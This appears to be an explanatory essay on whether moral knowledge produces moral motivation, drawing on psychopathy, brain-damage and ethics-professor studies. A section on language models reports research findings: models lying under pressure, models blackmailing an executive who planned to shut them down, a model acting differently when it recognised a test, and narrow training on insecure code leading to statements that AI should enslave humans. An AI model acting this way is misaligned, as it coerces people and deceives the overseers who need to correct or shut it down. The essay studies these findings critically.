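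Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, think that standard dilemmas fail to detect psychopathy's effect on moral judgement because people can answer them using abstract principles. They asked separately about frightening people and injuring them, and found that psychopathy affected judgements about causing fear much more. Perhaps someone who seldom feels afraid finds it hard to see why a threat is bad. If so, some psychopaths lack moral knowledge as well as moral motives, much as a truth-seeker that had never felt pain might not know what is bad about it.

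Researchers have also asked people with different levels of psychopathy either whether *they* found an act acceptable or whether *society* would. According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, the results suggest that psychopathy affects both people's own standards and their understanding of society's standards. Blair's patients and the Dutch offenders might have been reporting only society's view to please the staff.

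### Patients with frontal brain damage

Adina Roskies argued in 2003 that some people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low at the front of the brain, are counterexamples to internalism. The best-known case is Phineas Gage, a railway foreman whose character changed after an explosion drove an iron rod through his skull in 1848. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral psychology, empirical work in* (2012), patients with this damage typically do well on Kohlberg's tests, so they seem to understand moral terms. But they report little feeling about moral matters, and encountering such matters hardly changes their skin conductance, a measure of the slight sweating that comes with emotion.

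These patients are in one way better evidence than psychopaths, since most of them grew up with normal feelings and presumably learned what "wrong" means in the normal way. But the evidence comes from very few people. The best-documented case of intact moral reasoning is one patient, EVR, whom Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio described in 1991. A year earlier, Damasio and two colleagues had measured the skin conductance of five patients as they looked at disturbing pictures. The patients barely responded when they only looked, but they did respond when they had to describe what they saw. Neither task required them to decide what anyone ought to do.

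Michael Cholbi doubts that the patients have the moral beliefs they profess. We normally judge what people believe by what they do as well as what they say, and these patients' conduct doesn't fit their words. He also suggests that their injuries may make them poor judges of their own minds. Roskies replies that he has misread the research on this, and that we can't make sense of much of their behaviour unless we credit them with moral beliefs.

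Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine object that in Kohlberg's tests, people judge what a character in a story should do. Internalism may apply only to someone who judges, in a real situation, that *she* ought to do something now. Like Cholbi, they also question whether the patients lack moral motivation at all. A lack of sweating shows that a person isn't agitated, but people often calmly do what they think is right.

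According to Björklund and colleagues, Kennett and Fine reply that psychopaths' moral judgements are too erratic and inconsistent to show a real grasp of moral concepts. That reply fits Blair's results better than later results, in which psychopaths answered much like everyone else. Cholbi has argued that real cases of depression don't show the complete lack of moral motivation that philosophers describe.

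Roskies's patients are therefore fair evidence against simple internalism, but they don't refute it. Simple internalism would survive if the patients had even a faint motive to act on their moral judgments, and neither skin conductance nor behavior can rule that out.

Philosophers have also used brain research, with less success, to try to decide whether a belief can motivate without a desire. Some point out that normal action seems to need the brain's reward system, which also seems to be where our basic desires are. Actions that bypass it tend to be habits, or tics like those of Tourette's syndrome, which are hardly examples of moral conduct. But many anti-Humeans, like Nagel, accept that a desire comes before every normal action. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the remaining question is whether a moral belief can produce that desire.

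### Ethics professors and their students

If moral knowledge generally improved conduct, we might expect people who study ethics for a living to behave somewhat better than others. To test this, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed nearly 600 professors in the United States for *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014). About a third were ethicists, a third were other philosophers and the rest came from other departments. Their answers on eating meat were as follows.

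| | Thought it bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly | Ate such meat at their last evening meal |
|---|---|---|
| Ethicists | 60% | 37% |
| Other philosophers | 45% | 33% |
| Other professors | 19% | 45% |

The ethicists were 41 percentage points more likely than professors outside philosophy to disapprove of eating meat regularly, but only 8 points less likely to have had it for dinner. Schwitzgebel and Rust also sent the professors emails that appeared to come from students, and all three groups answered about three in five of them. The ethicists behaved no better overall on the other measures, which included voting and keeping in touch with their mothers.

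In 2019 Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner published a similar survey of 417 professors in German-speaking countries. They too found that ethicists behaved no better on most questions, but this time the ethicists reported eating less meat. Neither study can show that studying ethics has no effect on anyone, because people choose their professions, and some ethicists might have behaved worse if they had chosen a different one. Expertise in ethics is also not the same as knowing the moral truth, because professors know about moral *theories*, many of which contradict one another.

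Experiments with students give a more encouraging result. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 students in large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read an article, with an optional short video, and spent 50 minutes in a discussion group. Afterwards, 43% of those who had studied eating meat agreed that it is unethical to eat the meat of factory-farmed animals, compared with 29% of those who had studied charity.

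The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students, so they didn't have to rely on what the students said about their diets. Before the class, 52% of the larger purchases in both groups contained meat. Afterward, the share fell to 45% among students who had studied meat and stayed at 52% among the rest. In a later experiment by the same researchers with 730 students, the share fell from 51% to 42%, though they had receipts for only 113 of those students and had not assigned the comparison group at random.

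These experiments are good evidence that an ethics class can change what people do, but it is less clear how. The students may have formed a new moral belief that motivated them. They also learned how animals are treated, though, and someone who already dislikes cruelty needs only the facts about factory farms to stop wanting a burger. In that case the class gave facts to people who already cared, as the laboratory test did for the caring agent at the well. In the later experiment, half the students watched footage from factory farms. The footage made no detectable difference to their opinions but may have had a larger effect on what they bought. The researchers say they don't know which part of the teaching made the difference.

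Even if the arguments alone changed the students' behaviour, this would not show that the same arguments would change the behaviour of an agent without sympathy. Testing that would require giving the same class to people like Patrick and observing what they eat at lunch afterwards.

### Intelligence, cruelty and cooperation

Tests of moral knowledge don't show whether cognitive capability in general goes with better motives. *A meta-analytic review of the Dark Triad–intelligence connection* (2013), by Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues, combined 48 samples and found no consistent relation between general mental ability and any of the three "dark triad" traits: psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate people for one's own ends). One theory was that clever people are more likely to develop these traits because they can get away with exploiting others. Another was that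 less intelligent people develop them to make up for what they can't achieve in other ways.

This is about what we would expect if intelligence and concern for others were independent, but it only weakly supports Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. The participants were all human, and the differences in intelligence among them were small compared with the gap between humans and a superintelligence. Their goals also varied much less than the thesis allows, since it covers agents that want only to count grains of sand. The finding does count against the hope that each gain in intelligence brings a little more kindness, at least within the human range.

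Intelligence has a clearer connection with cooperation. In a 2019 study, Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos sorted people into groups by their scores on an abstract reasoning test, then had them play a repeated prisoner's dilemma for money. The groups cooperated about equally often at the start, but cooperation then rose to a very high level in the higher-scoring groups and declined in the others. The difference disappeared when the researchers lowered the chance that each game would continue for another round.

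The more intelligent players seem to have cooperated because, like the patient farmers, they were better at seeing when it would benefit them. If they had done so because they cared more about their partners, we would expect them to have cooperated in the shorter games too. The experiment is therefore evidence that capability can improve how people who need each other treat one another, but it does not show that capability makes them care.

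### What language models know and what they do

Researchers can separate knowledge from conduct more easily in language models than in people, because they can ask the same model a question thousands of times in different circumstances. By 2025, models could give moral advice that people rated highly. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Danica Dillion and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with advice from the philosopher who writes an advice column for *The New York Times*. Readers rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, thoughtful and trustworthy, but they were judging how good the advice seemed, not whether it was correct.

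*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), by Richard Ren and colleagues, measures whether models say what they believe. The researchers first ask a model a factual question in several neutral ways and treat a consistent answer as its belief. They check this belief against the facts to score its accuracy. They then put the model under pressure to say something else. In one example, it works as a public relations assistant for a notoriously fraudulent music festival, and someone asks whether the customers were cheated. The researchers count the model as lying if it contradicts its earlier answer, and as honest but mistaken if it repeats a wrong one.

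The benchmark has about 1,500 such examples, and the researchers used it to test 30 models. Larger models, trained with more computing power, had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest, and every model was openly honest in fewer than half the cases. This matches Williams's distinction between accuracy and sincerity, and it answers Patel's question to Musk about whether an AI could get physics right and still lie to us. The result may be partly because larger models are also better at following instructions, and the pressure to lie in these examples often came as an instruction. A model that lied for a music festival may only have been doing what it was told.

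*Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested conduct that was harmful as well as dishonest. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers control of an imaginary firm's email account. In the best-known version, the model learned that an executive was having an affair and intended to shut the model down that afternoon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of trials, and several models from other companies did so in about 80%. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical before they committed it.

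If a person had written this, we would say that he knew it was wrong and that his moral motive was weak or missing. But the researchers had designed the story to leave the model few other options, and the model may have treated it as fiction. In a version that required Claude Opus 4 to say whether it thought the situation was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55% of the trials where it said yes and 6.5% of those where it said no. We should not rely too heavily on these statements either, since the same model produced the reasoning they are supposed to explain.

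Companies have replaced the models in these studies with more capable ones, so the percentages are out of date. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was more capable than Claude Opus 4 in most respects, behaved this way far less often. The new model also remarked more often that it seemed to be in a test, and when the researchers suppressed its internal representations of being tested, it behaved badly somewhat more often. Anthropic had also changed how it trained the model, so comparing the two models can't separate the effect of greater capability from the effect of the new training.

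In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, 2026), Jan Betley and colleagues changed a model's training without making it more capable. They further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the person asking for the code did not know about. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave alarming answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. The effect did not appear when the researchers used the same flawed code but had the person ask for it to teach a class on computer security.

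The model learned very little about the world from either set of examples, and about the same amount from both. The sets differed in whether the code would deceive someone. Companies produce a similar change, with better results, when they train a model to be a helpful assistant. Before this training, a model can continue the diary of a devoted nurse or of a poisoner equally well. It already has much of the knowledge it will use as an assistant, but it doesn't consistently behave like one. In these systems, training explains differences in conduct that capability doesn't. Capability still affects how well a model can do what it was trained to do.

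### Whether models have motives

The blackmailing model may not have literally wanted to survive. Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued in *Role play with large language models* (2023) that we should think of such a system as playing a character. It was trained on many stories in which a threatened machine fights back, and it may have continued this one in the usual way. Similarly, an actor who plays Iago can scheme convincingly without wishing anybody harm. The comparison is limited, though, because the actor has wishes of his own offstage, while the model may never do anything except play a part.

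In a thinner sense, a "motive" can also be whatever makes a system steer towards the same result in many different situations. Whether language models have motives even in this sense is partly an empirical question. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported in *Utility Engineering* (2025) that larger models make more coherent choices between pairs of outcomes, as though each had a stable set of utilities. Other researchers have found that a model's stated preferences can change with the wording or layout of the question. We would not say that an agent cared about the villagers if it warned them when the question about the well was in a list but kept quiet when it was in a table.

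The thinner sense of motive is good enough for predicting what a model will do. If a model reliably blackmails people who threaten to replace it, those people need to know this, even if it is only playing a part. But a motive in this sense need not be moral care. A model that always warned the villagers might do so because its training had rewarded answers that sound considerate, and there is no agreed way yet to tell this from moral care. We have the same difficulty with the restaurant owner who keeps a clean kitchen, but we can at least be confident that he wants something.

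### Deciding what counts as a moral judgement

Philosophers disagree about whether to say that psychopaths, brain-damaged patients or language models make moral judgements, and some have asked other people. Shaun Nichols told people without philosophical training about a psychopathic criminal who says he knows that hurting others is wrong but doesn't care. A large majority said that the criminal really understood that it was wrong, which suggests that the ordinary concept of moral judgement is externalist.

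Björnsson, Eriksson and colleagues (2015), in *Motivational internalism and folk intuitions*, tried to replicate Nichols's study, got quite different results, and identified several problems with its design. In their own surveys, people were more willing to say that someone without moral motivation *understands* that an act is wrong than that he *believes* it is. The results suggest that most people have some internalist conception of moral belief, and are compatible with nearly everyone having one. The researchers add that if philosophers' theories have distorted their intuitions, externalists seem to have been affected more.

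The difference between understanding and believing fits the earlier dilemma about what a moral judgement requires. People may say the criminal understands because he can tell right from wrong, and hesitate to say he believes it because he isn't moved. But how people use the word "believe" can't show how a psychopath's state of mind affects his motives.

Kauppinen raises a more general worry about this kind of evidence in *Moral internalism and the brain* (2008). To use a psychopath or a patient as evidence against internalism, we have to decide that he makes moral judgements. An externalist will say he does, because he gives the right answers, and will count him as an amoralist. An internalist will say that someone so completely unmoved can't really be making moral judgements. Each has used a theory about moral judgement to interpret the case, so neither can use the case to support that theory.

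One response is to combine many kinds of evidence instead of looking for a single decisive case. Jesse Prinz draws on studies of child development, emotion, psychopathy and other subjects to argue that moral judgements are dispositions to have emotions, which motivate people to act. Björklund and colleagues think that progress probably requires combining evidence on this scale. Even if Prinz's theory is the best account of human moral judgement, it would not follow that every possible agent that reasons about right and wrong must have those emotions. A language model could pass all the tests of moral reasoning without them.

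Kauppinen's worry applies most clearly to the study by Cima and colleagues. An internalist and an externalist can agree that the 14 psychopaths had committed serious crimes, showed hardly any rise in stress hormones, and answered the dilemmas much as other men did. They disagree about whether those answers expressed moral judgements, and testing more psychopaths would not settle that.
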